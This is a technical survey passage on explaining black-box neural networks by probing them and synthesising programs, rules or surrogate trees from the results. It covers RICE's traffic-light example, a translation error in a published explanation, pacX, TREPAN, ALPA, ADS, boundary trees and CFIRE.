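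The same idea applies to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Normally we give an interpreter a program and an input, and get an output. If the interpreter is written as a relation, we can instead supply inputs and outputs and search for a program that connects them. Byrd's *Relational Interpreters, Program Synthesis, and Barliman* describes doing this for the programming language Scheme, and CNPInduce does it for CNP. CNPInduce's engine, which Paçacı and colleagues call a reversed meta-interpreter, can produce every CNP program that reproduces a given set of examples.

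CNP has an unusual design because the synthesis depends on it. *Compositional Relational Programming with Name Projection and Compositional Synthesis* (Paçacı, McKeever and Hamfelt, 2018) bases CNP on Combilog, an older language without variables. The meaning of each expression depends only on the meanings of its parts, which is central to the synthesis process. Programs without variables are hard to use, so CNP adds names for the arguments, such as "dist" and "go", but still has no variables.

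A relation can contain all twelve examples and still explain nothing, for instance if it allows both "stop" and "go" for every input. One remedy is to add examples of outputs that the network does not produce, and the file format has a true-or-false flag to mark them. Paçacı and colleagues used only positive examples. However, they declared "go" to be an output and state that any program CNPInduce finds will terminate and assign an output value. This appears to exclude a relation that allows both values for every input.

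### The program for the red light

CNPInduce could not cope with all twelve examples. Paçacı and colleagues attribute this to the number of "domains", meaning the five named quantities (three lights, the distance and the decision). They deleted the examples for amber and green, along with the inputs for those two lights. That left three quantities and the four red examples. The first program that CNPInduce suggested is a single nested expression, which is easiest to read from the inside out:

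- `ltValue(a,0.6)` tests whether a number *a* is less than 0.6.
- `iif(…,0.0,1.0)` gives 0.0 if the test succeeds and 1.0 if it fails.
- `proj(…,[a->dist,o->go])` attaches the names, so that *a* is the distance and the result is the decision.
- `const(rd,1.0)` requires the red light to be on, and `ande` joins this requirement to the rest.

When the light is red, the program outputs "stop" if the distance is less than 60 m and "go" otherwise, which reproduces all four examples. The threshold comes from the critical pair. 0.6 is the only number in the file that works in a less-than test, because a threshold of 0.59 would change the example at 0.59 to "go", and 0.78 would change the one at 0.60 to "stop".

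Paçacı and colleagues report no program for amber or green. Green would be trivial, but amber is harder because its decisions change from go to stop and back to go, which a single threshold can't produce. Hocquette and Cropper write in *Relational Program Synthesis with Numerical Reasoning* that existing synthesisers struggle with numerical values, and that learning intervals from several examples is especially difficult. Their system, NUMSYNTH, passes the numerical part to a solver built for numerical constraints.

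The complete rule can be written by hand in one line: stop if the light is red and the distance is below 0.60, or if it is amber and the distance is at least 0.09 and below 0.79. CNPInduce failed even at this size, though the weakness is not unique to it. In *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs*, Cropper and Hocquette call programs with many rules and conditions a major challenge for the field, and respond by learning small programs and combining them. *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis* (2025) breaks each example into smaller facts and learns the relations between those. For the traffic light, a similar approach would be to run the synthesiser once per light and join the three results.

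### Why these four examples fit many programs

Schmid and De Raedt describe input-output examples as an incomplete specification of a program. The red light shows how incomplete. The sweep covered 101 distances, and the four examples fix the decision at four of them. If we knew nothing else, each of the other 97 could be "stop" or "go", which leaves $2^{97}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$, different ways for a program to behave on the grid alone. Here are four of them, compared with what the network did in the sweep:

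| Program for the red light | Recorded examples reproduced | Agreement with the network on the red sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Stop below 0.60, otherwise go | 4 of 4 | 101 of 101 |
| Stop below 0.60 except from 0.20 to 0.30, otherwise go | 4 of 4 | 90 of 101 |
| Go at exactly 0.60 and 1.00, otherwise stop | 4 of 4 | 62 of 101 |
| Stop at exactly 0.00 and 0.59, otherwise go | 4 of 4 | 43 of 101 |

These programs all fit the examples, so the synthesiser's search order determines which one the user sees first. CNPInduce suggests short programs first. A user who rejects the first suggestion can ask for more, which also fit the examples but are longer and more complex. A single threshold takes less code than a list of special cases, so CNPInduce suggests the threshold first.

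Preferring the shortest program works well here because it restores information the file left out. A short program has little room for exceptions, so it will usually treat everything between two matching examples alike, and the probe had found no flips there. If the sweep had been too coarse and had missed a stretch in which the network drives on, the shortest program would have been the same, but wrong. Preferring short programs assumes that the network behaves simply wherever the file doesn't show otherwise.

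Which program is shortest also depends on the language. If CNP had no less-than test, the shortest program for the red light might well have been one of the lists of exact distances. If it had a built-in test for "between", the amber rule would be shorter. Whoever designs the language therefore influences the explanation before anyone has queried the network.

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, let the user make this choice. They query the black box at random inputs and search for decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. Each diagram gets one score for how often it agrees with the samples and another for how readable it is, which rewards small diagrams and the features the user prefers. Their method then returns a range of diagrams, none of which another diagram beats on both scores. One of their test cases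 is a module that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera to keep it on the centreline of a runway. Three of the diagrams they found for it scored as follows:

| Correctness on the samples | Readability |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.61 | 0.95 |

A method that returns only one explanation would have picked one of these using a weighting that the user might never see. Here, accepting a correctness score four points lower gives a much more readable diagram. In that diagram, the aircraft relies on the camera at any time of day if it starts within 0.5 m of the centreline, and only in the morning if it starts up to 2.5 m away. RICE doesn't let the user trade correctness for readability in this way, because CNPInduce considers only programs that reproduce every example.

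### A translation that reverses the rule

Few people can read CNP, so RICE has a final step in which the program becomes logic or English. Paçacı and colleagues give both versions. The logical one consists of two clauses:

$$\text{model}(Rd, Dist, Go) \leftarrow Rd = 1.0 \wedge Rd < 0.6 \wedge Go = 1.0$$
$$\text{model}(Rd, Dist, Go) \leftarrow Rd = 1.0 \wedge \neg(Rd < 0.6) \wedge Go = 0.0$$

The arrow means "if", so each clause lists conditions under which a light, a distance and a decision belong together. The clauses wrongly test whether $Rd$, the red light, is less than 0.6, whereas the program tests the distance. They also swap the decisions, so that passing the test leads to "go" and failing it leads to "stop". The English sentence, "when the Dist is less than 0.6 assign Go to 1.0", correctly tests the distance but keeps the swap. Under this rule, the car drives on when it is close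 to a red light and stops when it is far away.

Both the preprint and the published conference paper of Paçacı and colleagues contain these errors. The examples settle which version is right:

| Version of the explanation | Recorded red examples reproduced | Agreement with the network on the red sweep |
|---|---|---|
| CNP program | 4 of 4 | 101 of 101 |
| Logical clauses as printed | 2 of 4 | 60 of 101 |
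| English sentence | 0 of 4 | 0 of 101 |

The clauses as printed do better than the sentence only because their two errors interact. A red light that is on has the value 1.0, which is never less than 0.6, so the first clause can never apply. The second always does, and the result is "stop" at every distance. The correct translation is:

$$\text{model}(Rd, Dist, Go) \leftarrow Rd = 1.0 \wedge Dist < 0.6 \wedge Go = 0.0$$
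$$\text{model}(Rd, Dist, Go) \leftarrow Rd = 1.0 \wedge \neg(Dist < 0.6) \wedge Go = 1.0$$

The mistake came from translating the CNP program, not from the probing or the synthesis, and it affected the only version most readers would understand. Paçacı and colleagues state that software can translate CNP automatically, but not whether software made these translations. Two slips of this kind make translation by hand seem more likely. They compared the program with a plot of the network's outputs and noted that both change at 0.6, which confirms the position of the threshold but not which side of it means "stop".

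The final text needs testing as well as the program. Anyone could have caught this mistake by checking the English sentence against the four recorded examples. The random comparison between program and network that Paçacı and colleagues propose would have missed it because the program was correct. They also suggest automatically checking explanations against legal requirements expressed in logic. If that check had been run on the printed clauses, it would have assessed a car that stops for red at any distance, which is not how the network behaves.

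Translation is also unreliable when a language model does it. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, found that language models often produce misleading explanations of synthesised code, which doesn't look like code that people write. When they had a model propose explanatory names for a synthesised program, 24% of the names were accurate. The share rose to 79% when they gave the model detailed input-output data recovered from the synthesiser and had a program verifier and a second language model check its proposals before a user saw them.

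### Inaccurate networks and impossible lights

Paçacı and colleagues found that synthesis failed for networks with an accuracy below 90%. This is odd at first sight, because the synthesiser never compares the network's outputs with the correct answers. If the three lights were equally common, a network that always outputs "go" would have an accuracy of about 57% on the traffic rule. Yet every recorded example would have the output "go", so the shortest program would be a single constant.

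So low accuracy can't be the obstacle in itself. More likely, the less accurate networks had ragged boundaries, which produced more flips and therefore more examples that the program must reproduce exactly. Paçacı and colleagues observe that inductive synthesis works poorly on large amounts of noisy data, and they rely on the network to smooth out the noise in its 45,000 training examples first. If the network does this badly, the irregularities carry over into the examples used for synthesis. This limits RICE where people might need it most, since a network that has learned a confused rule is a good candidate for inspection.

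The probe can also reach situations that never occur on the road. Three lights can be on or off in eight combinations, but the training rule covers only the three with exactly one light on. The network still produces an answer for the others, such as red and green together. While developing the probe, Paçacı and colleagues noticed that it finds wrong behaviour in these irregular states as easily as in normal ones, and that the flips it finds there would carry over into the program. Test data drawn from normal traffic would never reveal this behaviour.

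The published experiment doesn't demonstrate this advantage, however, because all twelve recorded examples have exactly one light on. The red-light program also introduces a small risk of misreading. It no longer mentions the green light, so a reader could take it to cover red and green together, and none of its four examples tests that case.

### Other pairings of probing and synthesis

Before RICE, *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) proposed using programs to explain models. It argued that programs can express decision trees, rule lists, linear models and mixtures of them. Its prototype explains one prediction at a time. It randomly changes the input, runs the model on the changed inputs, and searches for a program that matches the model's outputs, giving more weight to inputs similar to the original. The search starts from some program and randomly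 grows, shrinks or replaces its parts. It keeps the program's expression tree below eight nodes and, within that limit, scores programs only by how well they match the model.

This prototype tolerates disagreement, so it can still produce a program when behaviour is irregular, but the program may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When Singh and colleagues explained a decision tree trained on hospital readmissions, they could compare the program with the tree. They found that the program was almost correct, except that it assumed the patient was alive.

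Other projects combined inductive logic programming with LIME, which fits a linear model around one prediction. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) used LIME to find the informative parts of an image and an older system, Aleph, to learn rules from positive and negative examples. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) stored LIME's explanations of many predictions and learned a concise logic program from them to capture the model's global behaviour.

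*IReEn* (Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz, 2020) deals with black boxes that already contain a program. The system uses only the black box's inputs and outputs to refine a set of candidate programs until one behaves like the original. On the Karel dataset, it found an approximately equivalent program in 78% of cases. A neural network is a harder target because there may be no short program that matches it.

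The closest relative of RICE is pacX, which Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, built around a feedback loop:

1. A synthesiser proposes a logical formula that fits all the examples collected so far.
2. A verifier draws random inputs, queries the model on them and compares its answers with the formula's.
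3. If they disagree on some input, that input becomes a new example and the synthesiser tries again.
4. If they agree on every input, the loop ends and the formula is the explanation.

The number of random inputs follows from the guarantee that the user wants. Suppose the formula may be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the user accepts a probability $\delta$ that the method breaks this promise. In round $i$, the verifier draws

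$$|T_i| = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil$$

inputs. With both values at 0.05, that is 74 inputs in the first round and about 14 more in each round after it. A formula that is wrong too often has a probability of at most $2^{-i}\delta$ of passing round $i$, and these probabilities add up to less than $\delta$ however many rounds there are.

The loop makes the explanation less dependent on the preference for short programs. The program that stops only at exactly 0.00 and 0.59 fits all of RICE's red examples, but it is wrong on about 60% of red-light inputs, so random queries would refute it almost at once. Shortness still matters because it helps guarantee that the loop ends. Neider and Ghosh prove that the loop must end if some formula explains the model perfectly and the synthesiser always proposes the smallest formula that fits. Each refuted formula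 is replaced by a larger one, so the search either stops early with a good enough formula or reaches the perfect one.

Random inputs locate a threshold less precisely than critical pairs do. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, a formula could place the red threshold almost 5 m from the network's and still count as good enough, while RICE's pair narrows it to 1 m. The two could be combined, using critical pairs to place the thresholds and random counterexamples to detect a wrong program.

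In practice, pacX usually ran out of time before its guarantee applied. It recovered a two-condition decision tree in 0.42 seconds, but when Neider and Ghosh used it to explain neural networks near particular inputs, it reached the 300-second limit on all three data sets. The formulas it had found by then were short, averaging six to seven conditions, and had accuracies of 0.69 on census records, 0.85 on irises and 0.89 on zoo animals. As with RICE, finding a program took much longer than querying the network, with the synthesiser taking up 96% to 99% of the time.

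## How are examples chosen for a tree or rule set that imitates the whole network?

RICE could sweep the traffic-light network because only one of the network's inputs was continuous. A full sweep is infeasible with twenty numerical features, so anyone building a surrogate for the whole network has to choose which few thousand inputs to query. Some methods generate inputs that resemble real cases, some concentrate on inputs near the network's decision boundary, and some use the unfinished surrogate to choose the next query. Concentrating on the decision boundary has done less well in comparisons than one might expect.

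### Fresh queries at every branch of a tree

Early rule extractors searched through combinations of conditions for ones that guaranteed a decision. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik replaced this search with a learner that fits rules to examples, using the network to label as many new examples as it needs. Craven and Shavlik found this more efficient than searching, both for rules whose conditions must all hold and for "m-of-n" rules, which require at least *m* of *n* conditions.

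Their later algorithm, TREPAN, produced the four decision trees whose fidelity and accuracy differed so much. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning, which is that every split divides the examples among the branches. The heart-disease data contain 303 patients, of whom about 273 are available for training in each round of testing. After four even splits, a branch holds about 17 of them, too few to choose a fifth split reliably. With a network to query, a branch never has to run short. TREPAN works as follows:

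1. Query the network on all the training examples and place them at the root of the tree.
2. Pick the unfinished branch where a split could raise fidelity the most.
3. Generate artificial inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that branch, and query the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 examples to choose a split from.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's decisions, then try to improve it by extending it into an m-of-n test.
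5. Query more inputs in each new branch. If nearly all of them get the same decision, the branch is finished.
6. Return to step 2 until every branch is finished or the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 2 ranks each branch $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03 and is split first. TREPAN therefore spends its effort where the surrogate is wrong most often, whether or not the network is undecided there.

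The test in step 5 can pass a branch even if a few of its inputs get a different decision. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs in a finished branch get the same decision. By an exact calculation, 59 identical answers are enough, since they would occur less than 5% of the time if only 95% of the inputs got that decision. But 59 random queries could easily miss a region that fills 2% of a branch.

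The inputs in step 3 are only roughly realistic. TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature from the training data but samples each feature separately, so an artificial applicant may have a very low income and a very large mortgage.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN on the four tasks with C4.5, a standard tree learner that they trained on the true labels. Tree size in the table is the total number of conditions in a tree.

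| Task | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 size | TREPAN size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 81.8% | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 87.6% | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 90.3% | 91.4% | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 89.2% | 90.8% | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN was more accurate on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. The m-of-n tests alone don't explain the gain, because a third learner that used such tests on the true labels also did worse than TREPAN. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the network's labels from that of the fresh inputs. A tree trained on the original examples, labeled by the network, would have separated the two.

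These networks had at most 40 hidden units. But the algorithm needs only a model's outputs, and Craven later applied it to ensembles of networks and to a network that controls elevators. *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (Lu and Ester, 2019) reports that others have since reinvented the idea several times. One version it describes, DT-Extract (2017), also generates new inputs at each node.

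### Sampling where the target model is undecided

TREPAN's artificial inputs can fall anywhere in a branch, including far from any decision boundary. Two later methods deliberately place artificial inputs near the boundary.

ALBA, by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), explains support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin. A subset of the training examples, the support vectors, determines the boundary and typically lies close to it. ALBA takes the support vectors from the trained model, generates extra points around them, labels those points with the model, and passes everything to an ordinary rule learner. Martens and colleagues report gains in accuracy and comprehensibility on several public data sets. However, a neural network has no support vectors, so ALBA can't explain one.

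ALPA removes this restriction. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) presents it as a method for any black box, which generates points around the training examples on which the model has low confidence. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, spell out the generator:

1. Query the model on the training examples and take those with the most uncertain scores.
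2. For each one, find the nearest training example that gets a different decision.
3. Sort these pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Create a new point on the line between the two members of each pair, and label it with the model.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough points.

In the bank example, the generator might pair a refused applicant who earns 39,000 with an approved one who earns 46,000, and add an artificial applicant who earns 43,000. Each pair spans the boundary, as a critical pair does, but is too wide to locate it exactly. Bisection would narrow the pair in a few queries, whereas ALPA scatters points along the line between the two applicants, and the rule learner then finds the threshold.

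ALPA needs numerical scores for its first step, so it doesn't work on a system that returns only a class. It also starts from training examples, so it would miss a second refusal zone above 500,000 if the training data contained nobody in that range.

### Sampling where the surrogate is undecided or wrong

The network's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to where the surrogate needs more examples. Suppose the surrogate already places the bank's threshold between 41,900 and 42,100. ALPA would keep adding points there because the network's score is close to 0.5, although there is almost nothing left to learn. At 600,000, the network may refuse with a score of 0.03 while the surrogate approves. ALPA would not prioritize this input, despite the surrogate's error, because the network's score is far from 0.5.

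An investigator can instead query the network where the surrogate is uncertain, for instance in a branch that contains few examples. Checking the surrogate's confidence requires no queries to the network. But the surrogate can be confident and wrong. If all its examples above 42,000 were approvals, it would predict approval at 600,000 with high confidence, even if the network rejects that input. Only a query there would reveal the error, which is why pacX tests its formulas on random inputs.

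| Query where… | Needed to choose the input | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| the network is undecided | the network's score for every candidate | errors where the network is sure |
| the surrogate is undecided | the surrogate alone | errors where the surrogate is sure |
| the surrogate has been wrong | earlier comparisons with the network | errors in places not yet compared |

Lu and Ester built an algorithm, Active Decision Set Induction (ADS), around the surrogate's uncertainty. Its surrogate is a set of if-then rules that predicts the positive class whenever at least one rule applies. The algorithm scores a rule set by its fidelity minus 0.01 for every rule, so an extra rule has to raise fidelity by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. It then improves the set step by step:

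1. Query the network on the real examples and start with no rules.
2. List the possible small edits, such as adding a rule or changing one condition.
3. Estimate the score that each edit would produce, with an interval around the estimate.
4. Compare the edit that has the best estimate with the rival whose interval reaches highest. If the intervals overlap, create one new input for each of the two edits, query the network on both inputs, and update the estimates. Continue until the intervals separate.
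5. Make the winning edit, or occasionally a random one to escape dead ends, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the best rule set found.

The interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\beta \sqrt{\rho_0 / \rho(r)}$$

where $\rho(r)$ is the density of examples in the region that the edited rule $r$ covers, $\rho_0$ is their density in the whole input space, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is. Four times as many examples in the region make the interval half as wide. With $\beta$ at zero the intervals vanish, and the algorithm makes do with the real examples.

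Lu and Ester create each new input by taking an existing example outside the rule and changing only the features that the rule mentions, so that it falls inside. If a rule covers incomes from 50,000 to 80,000, for example, they would take a real applicant with an income of 30,000, replace that figure with a random one in the range, and keep the other features unchanged. They chose this method because uniform random inputs didn't work well and estimating the data's distribution helped only slightly. The algorithm generates a pool of such inputs and queries the one farthest from its nearest neighbour.

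ADS was tested on census data with 48,842 records and a five-layer network that predicts income. To isolate the value of choosing inputs during the search, one comparison gave the same algorithm an equal number of artificial inputs in advance. The ADS paper also classifies RICE as a method that gathers its examples first and learns afterwards. F1 combines the share of the surrogate's positive predictions that match the network with the share of the network's positive predictions that the surrogate finds.

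| Artificial inputs | Fidelity | F1 | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 0.690 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Added before the search | 89.5% | 0.735 | 28 | 2.9 |
| Chosen during the search | 89.7% | 0.741 | 24 | 4.4 |

The extra inputs clearly helped. Adding them in advance raised F1 by 0.045, and choosing them during the search added only another 0.006, which could be chance with a single network and a single data set. It is also doubtful that choosing inputs during the search made the rule set simpler. That version has the fewest rules but about 105 conditions in total, against about 82 for the version that received its inputs in advance.

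DT-Extract did much worse on the same task, with an F1 of 0.357. It was right in 92% of the cases it called positive but found only 22% of the network's positives. Lu and Ester limited it to 24 rules to match ADS, so the result doesn't show how well a larger tree would do.

Saadallah and Morik (2020), in *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models*, also build the surrogate's training set in rounds, using the black box's predictions to decide how to extend it. They focus on decision trees, but the approach works with any readable model, and for predicting numbers as well as classes. They report that on several real data sets it was more robust than traditional ways of training surrogates.

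### How much does sampling near the boundary gain?

*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, the original ALPA paper, tested the method on neural networks, support vector machines and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), using 25 data sets. ALPA's rules had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than those of traditional rule learners. But traditional rule learners work without a black box, so this result doesn't show that points near the boundary are better than other points.

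Arzamasov and colleagues found this sort of gap throughout the literature. Of the 21 earlier methods they reviewed, only three had been compared with another method of the same kind. Many papers used fewer than seven data sets, and some produced models with hundreds of rules. Almost none of the papers tuned the baseline, and an untuned tree that overfits is easy to beat.

In their PRELIM experiment, Arzamasov and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and changed only the generator of artificial inputs. In each run, they took 100 or 400 examples from one of 30 data sets, trained a black box on them, had it label artificial inputs, and trained a readable model on the real and artificial examples together. They repeated this with 25 different samples from each data set. Most generators supplied close to 100,000 inputs for decision trees and 10,000 for other models. The black boxes were random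 forests and boosted trees, not neural networks, and the main aim was to get accurate readable models from little data. The results are therefore indirect evidence about explaining networks, although the experiment also measured fidelity.

With 400 examples, nearly every generator improved a decision tree that could grow freely. When the tree was limited to eight leaves, or its size was tuned, several generators tended to make it worse than a tree trained on the real data alone. These included ALPA's generator, uniform random inputs, and a generator that draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, but draws all its inputs at the start instead of drawing new ones at each node.

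The generators that consistently helped all produce examples that are close to the real ones and combine features realistically. One of them, kernel density estimation, in effect picks a real example and shifts all its features slightly. With a random forest as the target and 400 examples, it improved the accuracy of a tree of tuned size in 479 of 750 runs and reduced accuracy in 207. This method and three similar generators also raised fidelity, with almost no change in the number of leaves.

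The clearest figures come from subgroup discovery, the search for one rule that picks out a large group rich in a given class. The score is the share of examples that the rule covers, multiplied by the difference between the class's share of the group and its share of all examples. If a rule covers 20% of the examples, and the class makes up 80% of that group but 30% of all examples, the rule scores 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 10%. The table gives average scores for two search algorithms, BI and PRIM, with boosted trees as the black box.

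| Source of the examples | BI, 100 examples | PRIM, 100 examples | BI, 400 examples | PRIM, 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples, true labels | 7.5 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Real examples, relabelled by the black box | 7.7 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Uniform random inputs added | 6.9 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| ALPA's generator | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Kernel density estimation | 7.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

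ALPA's generator outperformed uniform sampling by 0.5 to 1.6 points but did no better than relabelling the real examples, which requires no artificial inputs. Kernel density estimation outperformed both. The comparison is a little unfair to ALPA because its generator sets its own sample size and may have produced far fewer examples. In most of these tests, however, the best source was additional real inputs labelled by the black box.

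Arzamasov and colleagues explain that some generators help only if the surrogate has many rules. The bank example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network refuses incomes below 42,000 and, through some quirk of training, those between 60,000 and 61,000 as well. An investigator places equally many points on each side of all three boundaries and fits a surrogate with a single threshold:

- "Approve above 42,000" is wrong about the points just above 60,000 and just below 61,000, a third of the total.
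- "Approve above 61,000" is wrong about the points just above 42,000 and just below 60,000, also a third.

The examples give no reason to prefer either rule, but on incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, the first has a fidelity of 99% and the second 82%. A surrogate with three thresholds would have reproduced the network perfectly from the same points. Points near the boundary show where decisions change but not how many cases each region contains, which is needed to choose the boundaries a short surrogate can leave out. Choosing 61,000 would be an extreme case of boundary shift.

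For a short surrogate, it makes sense to start with realistic inputs labelled by the network and use critical pairs to locate the important thresholds exactly. Critical pairs alone suit a surrogate large enough to represent every boundary they reveal, as the traffic-light program would have been.

### Keeping examples from both sides of the boundary

An investigator can show people the examples near the boundary instead of fitting rules to them. In *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) consider a company that shares a network but can't share all the data behind it. Their method selects a small set of training examples and arranges them in a tree where every link joins two examples of different classes.

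The method measures distances between the network's outputs for two examples, not between the examples themselves. For ten classes, the output is a list of ten shares that add up to 1. The tree grows as follows:

1. Sort the training examples by their distance from the decision boundary, and make the closest one the root.
2. Among the 32 nearest neighbours of the latest addition, look for an example of the class that the network considered second most likely. If there is none, take the next example on the sorted list.
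3. Find the closest example already in the tree. If the two have different classes, link them. Otherwise discard the new example as redundant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every example has been processed.

A new image gets the class of the closest example in the tree, and the path to that example serves as the explanation. For handwritten digits, 102 of 60,000 training images gave a fidelity of 99.72%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 119 of 50,000 gave 99.56%. An ordinary boundary tree, which takes the examples in random order, used 263 and 392 images, respectively, and had lower fidelity.

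The network's decision is the largest of the ten shares, so the distances already contain the answer, which makes these fidelities less impressive. The tree also can't place a new image until the network has processed it. The fidelities therefore don't show that a person who studied the 102 digits could predict what the network will do.

Wu and colleagues ran a pilot study with ten people who had no background in machine learning. When offered ten paths for an image, participants chose the tree's own path as the most helpful about 97% of the time for digits and 96% for photographs. However, seven of the ten paths were random walks, which should have been easy to reject. Participants' conclusions from pairs along a boundary were more informative. They noticed that the network classifies a digit as a 2 only if it has a long horizontal stroke at the bottom, and otherwise tends to classify it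 as a 7. They also suspected that it misclassifies birds with raised wings as aeroplanes. Both ideas held for a handful of test images that the researchers selected. The pairs also revealed several mislabelled training images.

Work from 2025 combines opposite-class pairs with rules. Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, use pairs to divide the input space into regions, each of which contains a piece of the boundary:

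1. Group the examples of each class into clusters, and let the centre of each cluster serve as a prototype.
2. For every example, find the nearest prototype of each class. Examples with the same two prototypes belong to the same region.
3. Remove regions that have too few examples or too few of one class, and reassign their examples.
4. Train a shallow decision tree in each region.

The method assigns a new case to the pair of prototypes with the smallest sum of squared distances from it, and the tree for that region classifies the case. On six data sets, the small trees together came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a single large tree, and each rule had three to six conditions instead of about nine.

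Blachnik and colleagues also claim a large saving in the number of rules, 7 to 26 against 185 to 882. But a tree three levels deep can't have more than eight leaves, and they report 7.33 leaves for trees of that depth, so their count must be the average per region. Multiplying it by the number of regions gives a different picture:

| Data set | Rules in one large tree | Rules per region | Regions | Rules in all regions (derived) |
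|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codrna | 882 | 15.2 | 33 | about 501 |
| Electricity | 550 | 26.2 | 25 | about 655 |
| Covtype | 691 | 26.8 | 12 | about 322 |
| Banana | 237 | 7.3 | 6 | about 44 |
| Ring | 185 | 23.7 | 14 | about 332 |
| Twonorm | 344 | 25.7 | 10 | about 257 |

Two of the six collections are larger than the tree they replace. They may not help someone who wants an overview of the model, but someone who wants to understand one decision still benefits because they only need the tree for that region. The tests also used the data sets' true labels, so they don't show how well the regions would follow a network's boundary. It would be easy to use a network's decisions as the labels instead, and critical pairs could replace cluster centres where the exact position of the boundary matters.

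### Building rules from explanations of single cases

CFIRE, which Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, tested on 700 networks, starts from real examples as well. It examines how the network reaches each decision and turns what the cases have in common into rules. For the individual cases it relies on a local explainer, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to one decision. One of the three explainers in their tests, integrated gradients, adds up the network's derivatives along a line from an average input to the case in question, so it is a form of sensitivity analysis. The others, LIME and KernelSHAP, query the network on altered versions of the case. CFIRE treats each class separately:

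1. Run the local explainer on every example that the network puts in the class, and keep the features that account for more than 1% of the total contribution.
2. Find sets of features that matter together in at least 1% of these examples.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box that contains the examples concerned. An income between 43,000 and 90,000 with debts between 0 and 20,000 would be one such box.
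4. If the box also contains too many examples of other classes, divide it with a small decision tree.
5. Select boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most, until they cover the examples of the class. Each box becomes a rule.

When the same examples support several sets, step 2 keeps only the largest. If age matters in every case where income and debts both matter, the method keeps the set of all three and drops the pair. This avoids too many overlapping candidates and makes the rules more specific. The whole procedure runs once per explainer, and the method keeps the rule set with the highest fidelity on the examples.

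Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 tasks, because equally accurate networks can reach their decisions in different ways and a result from a single network could be luck. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, which builds a rule around each case and then selects among those rules. When limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, Anchors failed to explain 564 of the 700 networks adequately, meaning that some class had no rule or that the rules were no better than chance, while CFIRE failed on 13. When Anchors could use as many rules as it needed, it failed on only 65 and had higher F1 and precision than CFIRE on eight of the 14 tasks, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules on average.

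CFIRE was also faster on nearly every task, taking 192 seconds on a spam data set where Anchors took more than two hours. However, it needs many queries, because the three explainers together evaluate the network about 800 times per example, or nearly 1.6 million times for the largest set, which has 1,975 examples. Integrated gradients also needs the network's derivatives, so a version that relies only on queries could not use it.

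The boxes never extend beyond the examples they enclose. This avoids unsupported rules for regions that nobody has examined, but it leaves some inputs without any rule. On the wine data, the rules had a precision of 0.85 but an F1 of only 0.66. The edges of the boxes also show where the network's decision changes less exactly than a critical pair would. If the highest income in a box is 90,000, the decision might change at 91,000 or at 300,000, and a few queries beyond the edge would narrow that down.

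Rules for different classes can also overlap, because CFIRE learns each class separately. In one example about blood donors, the rules for a network were:

- Class 0 (will not donate): amount above 250 and up to 4,250.
- Class 1 (will donate): recency above 1 and up to 4, and amount above 1,250 and up to 8,500.

A donor with an amount of 2,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both rules. CFIRE then predicts with the rule that was more accurate on the examples, but a reader sees two contradictory reasons.

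*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules built with KernelSHAP on a home-equity credit data set gave contradictory answers for 79% of test cases, even though their agreement with the network was high (F1 of 0.87).

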